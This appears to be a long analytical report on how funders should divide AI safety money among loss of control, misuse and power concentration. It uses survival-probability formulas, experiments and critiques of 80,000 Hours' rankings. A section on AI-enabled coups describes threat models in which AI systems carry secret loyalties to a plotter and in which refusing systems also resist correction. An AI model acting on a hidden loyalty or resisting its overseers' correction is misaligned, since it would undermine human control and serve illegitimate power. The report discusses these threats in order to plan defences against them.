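Participants also gave too little weight to baseline survival. They rightly spent more on risks that responded well to money, but they didn't favour the most dangerous risks nearly enough. Elga and colleagues measured this by fitting a simple rule with separate weights for baseline survival and addressability. The weight on baseline survival that best matched people's choices was 0.97, against 3.63 for the optimal allocations, so people gave it only about a quarter of the weight it should have had. For addressability, the weights were 2.39 and 2.98, a ratio of about four-fifths.

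The second experiment presented the problem in two ways meant to make it easier. One group of 797 people saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance, which makes the best use of the first dollar easy to find. Neither presentation helped, and in both groups the correlation between people's choices and the optimal ones was 0.52, down from 0.74 in the first experiment. The fitted weight on baseline survival was lower too. The multiplying factor may have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed a check on whether they were following the task, compared with about a third in the other groups.

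Elga and colleagues report that average allocations didn't differ significantly between the presentations. But one of their tests compared the average share per risk, which is always one-third when three shares add up to the whole budget, so that test could hardly have found a difference. The correlations are better evidence that the new presentations failed.

*The Worst-First Heuristic* (Lewis, Feiler and Adner, 2022) found the opposite bias. In its nine experiments, people could win a prize only if two independent events both happened. Suppose the chances are 20% and 40%. Raising the first to 35% or the second to 70% gives the same 14% chance of winning, so the two improvements are equally valuable. In one experiment, 59% of people would do a tedious typing task to improve the chance of the less likely event, but only 49% would do it for an equally valuable improvement to the more likely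 one. People still preferred to improve the less likely event when improving the more likely one would have been slightly better.

The bias was strongest among managers, who imagined running a self-driving car project that needed both its sensors and its navigation software ready on time. Of the 67 managers whose answers counted, 87% chose to help the team less likely to finish, although helping either team would have raised the project's chance of success by the same amount.

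It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. Lewis and colleagues mostly asked people to choose whether or where to make a single improvement, which draws attention to the worst obstacle, while Elga and colleagues asked for a three-way split, where an even division is an easy answer. Carelessness may also matter, because the people Lewis and colleagues excluded for it often favoured the stronger link. A third experiment, *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, had people pay to reduce a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of losing all their winnings in each of 100 rounds. They spent too much on the small risks and too little on the larger ones, which is closer to what Elga and colleagues found.

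None of these participants were choosing grants, and most were members of the public. In Elga and colleagues' experiments, participants received exact probabilities, which no grantmaker has. The tasks also included disasters that humanity was very unlikely to survive, and baseline survival matters much less when every risk is small. The experiments are a reason to calculate an allocation rather than choose it by intuition, but they don't show which way a particular funder is likely to err.

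Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision makers several complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in overall risk. They didn't test this, but Lewis and colleagues tested two similar approaches. When they told people how much each improvement would raise the overall chance of winning, the bias shrank to about 5 percentage points but didn't go away. When they presented the results of the two improvements as separate lotteries, people chose each about half the time, whereas 64% had favoured the weaker link when the same choice was framed as which link to improve. A funder's staff could therefore do better by comparing complete budgets side by side than by ranking grants one at a time.

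### Logarithmic returns

Elga and colleagues call linear returns unrealistic in most cases, and say their mathematics could accommodate diminishing ones. With logarithmic returns, as before, the value of the next dollar on route i is proportional to bᵢ / (sᵢ × Rᵢ), where bᵢ is the route's responsiveness and Rᵢ the spending on it. In the best division of a budget, the next dollar is worth the same on every route, because otherwise moving money would help. Spending is then proportional to:

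bᵢ / sᵢ

This is close to a rule for separable problems with logarithmic returns, which is to divide money in proportion to importance times tractability. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives a hypothetical example in which one cause is 300 times larger than another but might be 100 times less tractable, so the smaller cause should get about a third as much money as the larger one. For AI risks, bᵢ already combines importance and tractability, and dividing by sᵢ corrects for the other routes.

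Neglectedness no longer appears in the formula. It matters for the next dollar because it depends on how past money was spent, but someone dividing the whole budget chooses how much each route gets.

In the three-route example, total spending is $350 million, and b/s is 0.1 for loss of control, 0.04 for misuse and 0.0125 for power concentration. Dividing the money in those proportions gives about $230 million, $92 million and $29 million.

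| Division of $350m | Loss of control | Misuse | Power concentration | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current spending | $200m | $100m | $50m | 43.2% |
| Equal shares | $117m | $117m | $117m | 41.6% |
| In proportion to b alone | $198m | $119m | $33m | 43.2% |
| In proportion to b/s | $230m | $92m | $29m | 43.3% |

These shares are a first approximation, because moving the money changes s. For example, the chance of surviving loss of control rises from 0.600 to 0.608, so that route should get slightly less money. Repeating the calculation with the new values of s gives $228 million, $93 million and $29 million, and further rounds barely change the answer. A budget large enough to change survival substantially might require more rounds.

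Power concentration receives the least money in the example, but it still has $21 million more than it should. It is therefore neglected only in the sense that few resources go to it. The correction for the other risks matters most for misuse. A funder who ignored the correction would raise the misuse budget from $100 million to $119 million, whereas the corrected rule cuts it to $92 million.

The claim that power concentration is overfunded depends heavily on how responsive that risk is to spending. If one unit of log spending raised its route survival by 0.019 instead of 0.01, $50 million would be the right amount, and few analysts could tell those two numbers apart. The claim also depends on the total budget. If total spending rose to roughly $580 million, $50 million would be right even with the original estimate.

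The best division raises overall survival by only 0.14 percentage points, about as much as adding $7 million to work on loss of control, because the world's spending in this example happened to be fairly well divided already. Equal shares would lower survival by 1.6 points. A funder doesn't need to find the exact optimum, but splitting the money evenly to be fair to each field could be a serious mistake.

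How quickly returns diminish affects the split more than a second round of calculation does. Suppose the next dollar is worth the same today on each route as in the example, but progress grows with the square root of spending. The first approximation then becomes about $253 million, $81 million and $16 million. The more slowly returns diminish, the stronger the case for concentrating the budget, and it is strongest when returns are linear. Logarithmic returns never leave a route with no funding, because the formula makes the first few dollars enormously valuable. This is one place where the formula shouldn't be trusted, since a new field may have to spend those dollars on setting itself up.

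### When to recalculate

Few funders control the whole budget. A funder adding new money can't take $21 million away from power concentration, and can only choose which routes to bring closer to their best shares. In the three-route example, the first $45 million of new money should all go to loss of control. At that point, an extra dollar does as much good on misuse as on loss of control, so the funder should divide further grants between the two, with most still going to loss of control. Power concentration should get nothing until the other two routes have received about $230 million in new money.

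A small donor can ignore all this and use the marginal formula once. A large one can't, because its own grants make a field less neglected. With logarithmic returns, doubling the money in a field halves the value of the next dollar. A grant equal to a tenth of a field's budget does about 5% less good than the value of the first dollar would suggest, which hardly matters given how rough the other estimates are. For a grant that doubles the field's budget, the marginal value overstates the benefit by 44%. The funder should instead calculate the gain from the whole grant, G:

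gain in sᵢ = bᵢ × ln(1 + G/Rᵢ)

A funder can use the size of a route's lead to judge when to recalculate. Loss of control starts ahead of misuse by a factor of 1.25 and loses that lead once spending on it has grown by a little under 25%. If a route leads the next by a factor of five, spending on it can grow to several times its original level before the order changes.

Following this rule would mean recalculating too early if returns fall more slowly than logarithmically. Cotton-Barratt simulated a field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with people working on all the unsolved problems at once. Doubling the resources from 1,000 units to 2,000 reduced the value of the next unit by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9, because the field was further from running out of problems. He was sceptical of the slower decline, since solving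 problems in a real field often raises new ones. Halving the marginal value for each doubling of resources is therefore a reasonable default for a broad field, though perhaps too steep for one with few tasks.

Other funders' grants have the same effect. Suppose two funders with $45 million each make the same calculation on the same day and give everything to loss of control. Spending on it rises to $290 million, and an extra dollar is then worth about 1.2 times as much on misuse as on loss of control. Each funder followed the right rule but used out-of-date figures. They could avoid this by sharing their plans or taking turns. A funder who can do neither should at least count the grants it expects others to make.

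A change in one route's survival is also a reason to recalculate, even if spending hasn't changed. If new evidence halved s₁ and left responsiveness unchanged, the best share for loss of control would rise from 66% to 79% of the budget.

### Uncertain estimates

In Elga and colleagues' model, uncertainty alone is not a reason to spread money across routes, though people often treat it as one. If a funder's uncertainty about each route is unrelated to its uncertainty about the others, expected overall survival depends only on the average values of s and a. Two routes with the same averages should therefore get the same treatment, however uncertain the estimates for one of them.

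The funder has to average s and a separately, then divide the average s by the average a. If a for the second risk in the two-risk example is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, its average is still 0.4. Dividing s by that average gives a complacency of 1.25, as before, and the risk keeps its eighth of the budget. Averaging the two possible complacencies, 5 and 0.71, would instead give 2.86, and the risk would wrongly get nothing.

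Uncertainty does favour spreading the budget when the funder doesn't know which route is more dangerous. Suppose the probability of surviving is 0.2 for one risk and 0.5 for the other, but each is equally likely to be the worse one. A funder who guesses which is worse and spends 0.875 of the budget on it ends up with overall survival of 0.3025 if the guess is right and 0.2125 if it is wrong, an average of 0.2575. An even split gives 0.28 either way. The even split does better on average because the funder's best estimates for the two risks are the same, which leaves no reason to favour either.

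Most funders have some idea which route is worst but aren't certain. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* argues that because estimates of existential risk can be wrong by orders of magnitude, the top-ranked threat probably ranks first partly because someone overestimated it. Any rule that sends money to the route with the lowest estimated survival or the highest estimated responsiveness has the same problem, since it also picks out the largest errors. The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the average, moving the least reliable ones furthest. If the funder in the two-risk example moved both survival estimates halfway to their average of 0.35, the best division would change from 0.875 and 0.125 to about 0.69 and 0.31.

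Learning which of the two risks was worse would let the funder replace the even split with the best split, raising the overall chance of survival from 0.28 to 0.3025. Without that information, the funder would need a budget about 10% larger to achieve the same gain. Research that could settle the question for less than that increase should come before the grants, provided the funder can wait for the answer.

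## Allowing for work on one route that changes the risk from another

Every calculation so far assumes that a grant for one route does not change the chance of surviving the others. This is often false, because the same AI system has to be safe on all three routes. For instance, training a model to follow instructions affects both what it does by itself and what it will do for someone who wants to seize power.

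A cross effect is a change in the risk from one route that results from work on another. For small changes, the product formula becomes:

change in S ≈ S × (change in s₁ / s₁ + change in s₂ / s₂ + change in s₃ / s₃)

In the three-route example, the chance of survival is 0.6 for loss of control, 0.9 for misuse and 0.8 for power concentration. An alignment grant that raises the figure for loss of control by 1 percentage point does not improve the overall chance of survival if it also lowers the figure for power concentration by about 1.3 points.

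### Techniques that nobody uses

A safety technique reduces risk only if someone invents it and the developers of dangerous systems then use it. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a solution exists in time and, if it does, a 0.2 chance that developers use it. The chance that it protects anyone is then 0.1. Raising the chance of a solution by 0.1 adds 0.02 to that figure, while raising the chance of use by 0.1 adds 0.05. Both steps have to succeed, whereas a single layer of defence can be enough to prevent harm. Improving one step therefore helps more when the other is likely to succeed.

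Governance work can get techniques adopted, and fewer people do it, but the difference in numbers is only a weak reason to give it more money. On Longterm Wiki's count of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers, and with logarithmic returns, neglectedness alone makes an extra person in governance worth 1.2 times as much as an extra technical researcher. The low chance of adoption multiplies this by 2.5, to three times as much. If we swap the two probabilities, the technical researcher is worth about twice as much, even though governance still has fewer people.

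These figures assume that doubling either group would raise its probability by the same amount, and that all 500 non-technical staff work on adoption, although some surely don't. They also assume that new solutions are as likely to be used as old ones. If the extra research produces only expensive techniques with a 0.05 chance of adoption, it adds 0.005 instead of 0.02.

Work to get companies to adopt safety measures on one route also affects the risk from other routes, because companies skip safety measures for similar reasons on every route. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe competitive races, indifference to known risks and failures of coordination as amplifiers that make every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe.

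In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) use the term "uniform improvements" for measures that reduce the risk of either AI takeover or human misuse without increasing the other. Their candidates include slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before deployment, clarifying who is liable for harm, and making AI providers check who their customers are. They see this as a substantial, though not decisive, reason to favour such measures over narrow technical work. In the three-route example, a law that raises survival by 1 point on both loss of control and misuse adds 1.21 points to overall survival, while a technical grant that raises it by 1 point on loss of control alone adds 0.72.

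The best objection is that a law can't make companies use a technique that doesn't exist. Governments may also act too late or on too little evidence, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge. Some policies reduce the risk from one route but increase it from another. Publishing a powerful model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) lets independent researchers study it and keeps a few people from monopolising it, but it also lets anyone remove the model's safeguards. An analyst therefore has to check how each governance policy affects each route, rather than assume it reduces every risk.

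### Problems that decision-makers can't see

Success in some safety work might lower the overall chance of survival. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) distinguishes safety problems that company leaders and policymakers can see and understand from those that are obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while a visible problem remains unsolved, but may well deploy one with a hidden problem. Solving the visible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the hidden one.

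Suppose the chance of surviving the visible problems is 0.7 and the chance of surviving the hidden ones is 0.6, so the chance of surviving both is 0.42. (These numbers are not Dai's.) If a research programme raises the first to 0.8 but lowers the second to 0.5 by bringing deployment forward, the chance of surviving both falls to 0.40. The programme breaks even if the second probability falls to 0.525. If each extra year of work on the hidden problems raises the chance of surviving them by 0.02, deployment would have to come almost four years earlier to reach that point. A programme that brings deployment forward by only six months would still be well worth funding.

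When asked for examples of visible problems, Dai mentioned models that help terrorists build bioweapons or openly express a wish to cause human extinction. Hidden problems are harder to illustrate, because most people who can't see one will dismiss the example. Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* includes risks from interactions between people and AI systems. The argument can also apply across routes, with work on one increasing the risk from another. If a company won't release a model until it refuses to help with bioweapons, better misuse safeguards could bring forward a loss of control that nobody at the company expects. One reader said the post made them care slightly less about protecting against AI-related chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

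Dai expects hidden problems to be neglected, since funders and researchers often miss the same problems as leaders. The post's main advice is to make hidden problems visible, which Dai considers almost as good as solving them. Once a problem is visible, though, further work on it can become harmful if other problems are still hidden. A small headcount would therefore be a reason to work on a problem only until people notice it.

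Much of the disagreement in the comments was about whether visible problems delay deployment. One commenter called the idea that they do "the halt assumption" and noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's model Grok had called itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if someone clearly showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third thought leaders could already see the alignment problem and were ignoring it because the only known solution, not building the systems, would mean giving up too much. On that view, safety techniques that required smaller sacrifices would be more likely to be adopted and wouldn't bring deployment forward.

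Dai replied that the argument could be restated to cover only problems that are likely to delay deployment. This preserves the logic, but the argument then counts against fewer projects. An analyst also has to ask what a company is waiting for before it deploys a model, and the answer may change from one model to the next.

One commenter called the model far too simplified, citing the job that had prompted Dai's post. Joe Carlsmith was leaving Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its AI, Claude, and the document setting out how it should behave. The commenter thought that Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay a system because that document was poor, and that without Carlsmith the document would be worse but dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. On that view, survival in the example above would rise from 0.42 to 0.48, because the chance of handling the hidden problems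 would stay at 0.6.

The same commenter argued that work is most useful once a problem is visible, because researchers can reproduce it and test solutions. Dai had compared visible and hidden problems while holding tractability fixed, but visibility and tractability tend to rise together. The commenter conceded that visible problems are also less neglected. Another reply suggested that visibility comes in degrees, so work on a partly visible problem may make people notice the rest of it. For example, research that repeatedly breaks a model's safeguards could strengthen the case for caution.

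Work on visible problems may also make later work possible, because researchers may need to align today's models before they can learn how to supervise much more capable ones. Dai attributes this argument to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who worked on training models with human ratings. Dai questions how promising the current methods for supervising more capable models are, and asks whether it would be safer and more valuable to work on even less visible problems.

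Another commenter worried less about timing than about the methods, arguing that work on visible problems often makes hidden ones worse. Training on human ratings was the central example. If the commenter is right, this harm would remain even if the deployment date never moved, so an analyst should estimate it separately from any effect on timing.

Some of the dispute is about whether today's hidden problems will become obvious before deployment. People who expect this can work on solutions now and have them ready in time, while those who expect leaders to miss the problems have more reason to spend their time on persuasion. Dai's follow-up post also mentions trying to convince leaders that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers can see. That would give leaders a reason to be careful even after every visible problem had been solved, but it would be difficult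 to turn into a rule because nobody can say when an unseen problem is gone.

### Systems that obey the wrong people

An AI system that reliably does what its operators want is less likely to escape human control, but it may be more useful to operators who want to seize power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques involve this tradeoff. They write that without some alignment, nobody could get a highly capable system to carry out a long plan for them. They count seizing power with AI as misuse, but this report counts it as power concentration.

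*AI-enabled coups* explains why obedience could matter so much. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order. A leader with AI systems to do those jobs would need far fewer people. The head of an AI project might also build systems with a secret loyalty and use them to build later generations with the same loyalty, some of which could end up running military equipment. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces could not intervene, so a plotter might not need to control the whole army.

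In the three-route example, suppose alignment research raises the chance of surviving loss of control from 0.60 to 0.65. If nothing else changes, overall survival rises from 43.2% to 46.8%. If the systems' obedience also lowers the chance of surviving power concentration from 0.80 to 0.75, overall survival rises only to 43.9%, about four-fifths less of an increase. If the chance of surviving power concentration falls below about 0.74, the research lowers overall survival. Nobody has measured these effects, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, but an effect of this size would matter more than the correction for complementary risks in most of the earlier examples.

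The standard reply is that alignment can include refusing to help with a coup. A system aligned with everyone's interests, instead of its owner's, would not ignore the interests of outsiders. If it also aimed to resist misuse and was far more capable than people, it would probably succeed most of the time. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that such a system is possible in principle, so the tradeoff isn't built into the idea of alignment.

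Their doubts are practical. A small amount of further training can undo current safety training, and the developers, who may be the ones attempting the coup, are best placed to do it. Companies also have commercial reasons to sell systems that follow instructions. The paper that introduced constitutional AI, a method of training a model with feedback from another model, acknowledged that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". A model's refusal might therefore stop an ordinary customer but not the chief executive of the company that developed it.

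One proposal in the comments on *AI-enabled coups* would make that harder. Companies sometimes train a "helpful-only" version of a model, which doesn't refuse requests, and a commenter asked why they need to. Someone replied, agreeing that companies could plausibly do their internal work with models that still refuse, make special versions only for particular tests, and delete those versions afterwards.

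Refusal can increase the risk from another route, because a system that resists anyone who tries to redirect it may also resist engineers trying to correct a mistake in its goals. Another commenter preferred systems that people can adjust, since bad values might otherwise be locked in forever. A narrow refusal to help anyone take power illegally seems less dangerous in this respect than a general commitment to a fixed set of values, though the system would still need a way to tell a legitimate order from one that is part of a coup.

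The tradeoff also applies to work on preventing coups. *AI-enabled coups* considers coups comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected, and says the case for working on them would be strong even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover. A commenter replied that a coup might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race to build more powerful systems. Suppose a coup loses 10% of the value of the future and an AI takeover loses all of it. Preventing coups then does harm on average if more than 10% of them would have stopped an AI takeover.

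Another participant answered that coups would mostly replace good futures. A plotter has to trust AI systems with power and can't easily ask people to supervise them, since most people would oppose the plan. If the systems hand the power back to the plotter, alignment is probably going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. Others were less sure, because misaligned systems might keep a human leader in place as long as one was useful to them. The post's author has also argued that one person ruling the world might be worse than AI takeover, in which case the objection fails.

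Neglectedness can't settle this argument, because the size of the field doesn't affect what would have happened without the coup. People in the discussion reached some agreement that each measure should be judged separately. Alignment audits could find secret loyalties as well as unintended goals, and better security could stop insiders from tampering with a model. Both measures should reduce both risks. Putting a political ally in charge of an AI company might reduce the risk of a rival's coup, but it would do nothing for alignment and could easily make the ally's own coup more likely.

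### Buying time

Slowing AI development gives alignment researchers longer to work, which raises the value of hiring them. A team that reduces the risk of losing control by 0.1 points a year removes 0.5 points in five years and 0.7 in seven. But a delay also prolongs exposure to dangers that a safe, highly capable AI system might have helped prevent.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) tried to compare the two. He guessed that a superintelligent system built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about 1 percentage point. Using Toby Ord's estimates, he put the added risk from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar dangers at about 0.003% a year, roughly 300 times less than a year of research would remove.

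Other new technologies are a larger concern. Engineered pandemics and other risks from human activity, some of them unforeseen, add up to about 8% over the century on Ord's figures, close to his 10% for AI. If that risk is spread evenly, each year of delay lowers the chance of surviving it by about 0.09%. One point off a 50% risk raises the chance of surviving AI by 2%. On these numbers, delay is worthwhile as long as a year of research lowers AI risk by more than about 0.05 points. (McAleese did not calculate this threshold.)

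That leaves a wide margin in case his guess is too optimistic, but the calculation omits some cross effects. Computer hardware may keep getting cheaper during a delay, so more groups could afford to build a dangerous system once the delay ends. McAleese thinks this would worsen races and make coordination harder. Returns to alignment research should also diminish eventually, and further delay would then no longer be worthwhile. He prefers to slow the most dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect people, which avoids some of the tradeoff if governments can manage it.

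How a delay is achieved can also affect the risk of a coup. A government might slow private companies by moving all advanced AI work into one national project. *AI-enabled coups* includes a fictional account of a coup in which the director of such a project replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. A delay enforced by several independent bodies would probably carry less of this risk.

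A pause by one company could also have the opposite effect from a pause by all of them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical reading of the company's 2026 safety policy, cites Anthropic's argument that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. The critic dismisses this as an excuse and objects that the policy no longer ensures Anthropic will keep the practical ability to pause. Whether a pause by one company would raise the risk depends on how close its competitors were and how careful they would be if they took the lead. The policy is good evidence of what Anthropic was prepared to propose, but not evidence that such a pause would raise the risk.

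### Estimating the total effect

An analyst can handle all these cases in the same way.

1. List every route the work could affect, including dangers outside AI if it changes the date of deployment. For a technique, write down who would have to adopt it.
2. Mark each effect as positive, negative or unclear, and describe how it would happen. If nobody can describe a mechanism, leave the effect out.
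3. Estimate each route's survival with and without the work. Multiply the survival probabilities in each case, and subtract one product from the other.
4. If the sign or size of an effect is unclear, repeat the calculation with each plausible value. When the routes depend on the same unknown, do this within each scenario and then average the results.

The table applies this to three invented grants in the three-route example. The last two columns give the gain in percentage points.

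| Grant | Loss of control | Misuse | Power concentration | Gain if only the main route changes | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making systems more obedient | 0.60 → 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.80 → 0.79 | 1.44 | 0.88 |
| Misuse safeguards that allow an earlier release | 0.60 → 0.58 | 0.90 → 0.93 | 0.80 | 1.44 | −0.05 |
| Audits for secret loyalties | 0.60 → 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.80 → 0.82 | 1.08 | 1.82 |

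The audits rank last if the analyst counts only their effect on the main route, and first if the analyst counts their effects on every route. The misuse grant is the hardest to judge, because its total depends on whether the company would release the model earlier. If there is an even chance that the release date stays the same, the grant's expected gain is about 0.7 points, which is still less than the gain from either of the other two options. Before rejecting the grant, a donor could ask the company what it is waiting for before it releases the model.

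## How funders and advisers have used neglectedness to compare alignment, misuse and governance

Funders and advisers who publicly compare AI risks usually write that a problem is large, that few people work on it and that progress looks possible. They rarely estimate how likely humanity is to survive each risk. Their conclusions may still be right, because including those estimates might not change how the risks rank.

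### Loss of control

80,000 Hours ranks problems for people choosing careers. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) describes the list as the issues where "additional people can have the greatest positive impact". This is the right basis for the ranking because it concerns marginal value rather than the size of each problem.

80,000 Hours rates power-seeking AI as its top problem, and *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives neglectedness as one of the reasons. The organisation estimated in 2022 that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. It cites a 2025 count of 1,100, and thinks a few thousand people now work on major AI risks of all kinds. It compares this with the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

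This is a reason to work on AI risk instead of climate change, but not to prefer work on loss of control to work on misuse or power concentration, and 80,000 Hours doesn't claim otherwise. The profile's neglectedness argument also leaves out the chance that another route leads to catastrophe even if alignment succeeds. Accounting for that chance would reduce the value of alignment work by about a third, based on the expert panel's figures given earlier. 80,000 Hours believes that choosing the right problem can multiply a person's impact by more than 100, so a reduction of a third would be unlikely to put climate change ahead.

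The field's growth is harder to reconcile with the ranking. 80,000 Hours has considered AI the most pressing problem since 2016. If the number of people working on it has risen from 300 in 2022 to 3,000 and returns are logarithmic, an extra person would now achieve a tenth as much as one did then. AI could still come first if its lead was large enough or if the risk has grown. 80,000 Hours thinks powerful systems will probably arrive sooner than it once expected, but it doesn't show how much this offsets the field's growth.

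Some of that growth may come from a change in who is counted. Qureshi (2025), in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, explains that the profile replaced a 2022 article on existential risks from AI in general. The topic is now narrower, but 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the "few thousand" still covers all major AI risks, which makes power-seeking AI look less neglected than it is.

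80,000 Hours also estimates in its list of problems that fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing AI risks, an issue it calls "hugely neglected". In its career guide, it counts about 1,000 people working on alignment and control alone. The two figures suit different comparisons. Mistakenly using the 10,000 figure for alignment would turn the earlier 25-fold advantage of power concentration into a 250-fold one.

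The profile lists technical research and governance as two ways of tackling the same problem, so it does not compare a route to harm with an approach to reducing it. It also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but most thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI. A reader who saw only the first result would overestimate how tractable the problem is.

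An older 80,000 Hours article, *The case for reducing existential risks*, avoided most of the difficulty by scoring all existential risks together. This works well for comparing them with global poverty, because it doesn't require separating the risks from one another. The article includes Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, including a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. His separate estimates add up to about 19%, slightly more than his total of 1 in 6 (about 17%), as expected if more than one catastrophe could happen.

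Correcting for complements hardly affects the choice between AI and pandemics on Ord's numbers. They imply a 90% chance of surviving AI and a 96.7% chance of surviving pandemics, so the correction favours AI by about 7%.

### Power concentration

80,000 Hours added a profile on AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list in June 2025. In its current profile, on extreme power concentration, it calls the problem "so neglected that it's hard to tell yet how tractable it is". 80,000 Hours is careful not to assume that a neglected problem has plenty of easy work left, because if few people have tried anything, nobody knows what works.

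80,000 Hours gives reasons for and against optimism about preventing extreme concentration of power. Almost everyone would lose from it, including most people who are powerful today, and some technical measures look feasible. But AI could weaken people's ability to understand what is happening and organise against it, and people in authority might remove safeguards once they became inconvenient.

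As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant programme on the problem, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. Assuming each person costs $100,000 a year, $4 million would pay for 40 people for a year, about as many as already work in the field. A second programme of that size could nearly double the effort, so its funder would need to use the earlier calculation for large grants.

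The profile covers other routes in more detail than most comparisons do. A single AI developer would have no competitors to race against, so it might take more care to avoid an AI takeover. Fewer people would have access to dangerous capabilities, which would reduce misuse. But the struggle to become that developer could raise the stakes of competition and encourage everyone to take more risks. 80,000 Hours isn't sure whether the overall effect on other AI risks is good or bad.

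It concludes that the problem is still worth working on because it is important and neglected in its own right. This doesn't quite follow, because neglectedness multiplies the effect of a grant and so can't make up for an effect that might be harmful. In the three-route example, work that raises the chance of surviving power concentration by 1 point does harm overall if it also lowers the chance of surviving loss of control by more than 0.75 points.

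The conclusion does hold for some of the projects the profile recommends. Alignment audits, for example, should help on both routes. Stricter government oversight of AI companies is less certain to help, since it could make a coup by executives harder but one by officials easier. 80,000 Hours gives this example, and also warns that publicising the risk could give ideas to people who want power.

The profile advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, partly because there are so few jobs. The exception is people who are well placed to help, for whom direct work is probably the best option. This advice is consistent with the high ranking, because an extra person could add a lot of value but only if they can find a job working on the risk. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile, called it a "waymarker" in *New 80k problem profile* and asked readers not to take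 it as a consensus view.

Adjusting for the fact that safety depends on handling every risk wouldn't overturn this ranking. 80,000 Hours rates AI takeover as the more pressing problem, and if it is also the risk humanity is less likely to survive, the adjustment favours alignment. The adjustment is also likely to be small compared with the uncertainty about what the first few dozen people can achieve.

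### Misuse

80,000 Hours ranks misuse lower on its list, among the emerging priorities, but counts engineered pandemics as a core problem. A terrorist group that used AI to design a virus would fall under both. Misuse may therefore rank lower because of how 80,000 Hours divided the subject, and its rank doesn't show that it is less dangerous or less neglected than the other routes.

80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* (2025) opens with the example of nuclear weapons. International norms have helped prevent further nuclear attacks since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Advanced AI could speed up science so much that some people expect a century of progress in a decade, leaving less time to develop norms for new weapons. If that happens, the number of people working on safeguards today will be a poor guide to how neglected misuse is when those weapons appear.

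A funder using the list to divide money between the three routes would have to move the part of engineered pandemic risk that comes from misuse back into the misuse category, and count the people working on it there too. Misuse would then look more important, but also less neglected, because biosecurity is older than AI safety and has its own funders.

### Technical research and governance

Coefficient Giving's criteria are better suited to choosing between whole causes than to dividing a budget within AI, where technical research and governance address the same routes. If the funder finds that fewer people work on governance, it still has to know whether the two are layers of defence against one catastrophe or steps that both have to succeed, as in the earlier example of techniques that nobody uses.

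A similar question arises between technical fields. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides safety research into four areas. Robustness research helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, and monitoring finds dangers such as malicious use and hidden abilities. Alignment makes the systems themselves less dangerous, while systemic safety improves the surrounding institutions and defences.

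They connect these areas to a standard equation from risk analysis:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure to it, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Systemic safety can reduce all three. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the multiplication sign only to show that the parts interact. If we take it literally, though, alignment and robustness work like the layers of defence described earlier, so low funding for one is less worrying if the other is likely to succeed.

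The paper also scores research problems on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that such scores can guide individuals at the margin but not a whole research community or a grantmaker, and that people give neglectedness too much weight because it is the easiest factor to estimate. The first warning matches the budget calculations above, where neglectedness dropped out of the calculation once a funder controlled all the money. The second applies to AI safety, where staff are easy to count from websites but nobody knows what twice as many would achieve.

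It is easy to count neglect twice when scoring research problems, once under neglectedness and again under tractability. Scores also go out of date. Safety papers have shifted so far towards robustness and defence since 2020 that a neglectedness score from 2022 is a poor guide to how neglected those topics are now.

Another of the paper's arguments seems to weaken the case for neglectedness. Engineers say a system that works 90% of the time has one "nine" of reliability, and one that works 99% of the time has two. Each extra nine cuts the chance of failure to a tenth of what it was. If the failure is the end of civilisation, an extra nine makes civilisation last ten times as long on average. Hendrycks and Mazeika infer that returns to reliability don't diminish steeply.

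That is true when there is only one way to fail. In the earlier example of two routes that each carry a 1% annual risk, an extra nine on one of them would raise civilisation's expected lifetime from 50 years to only about 91, and the next nine would add about 8 more years. Even a field with steady technical progress can therefore have sharply diminishing returns while other routes remain dangerous. (The two-route figures are not in the paper.)

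AE Studio, a technology company, made neglectedness the main principle of its alignment research. Under its "neglected approaches" agenda, the company looks for promising ideas that few others are pursuing, including some from neuroscience. This is a sensible way to find ideas for small experiments, because established researchers may well share blind spots and a small company adds little by repeating what larger ones already do.

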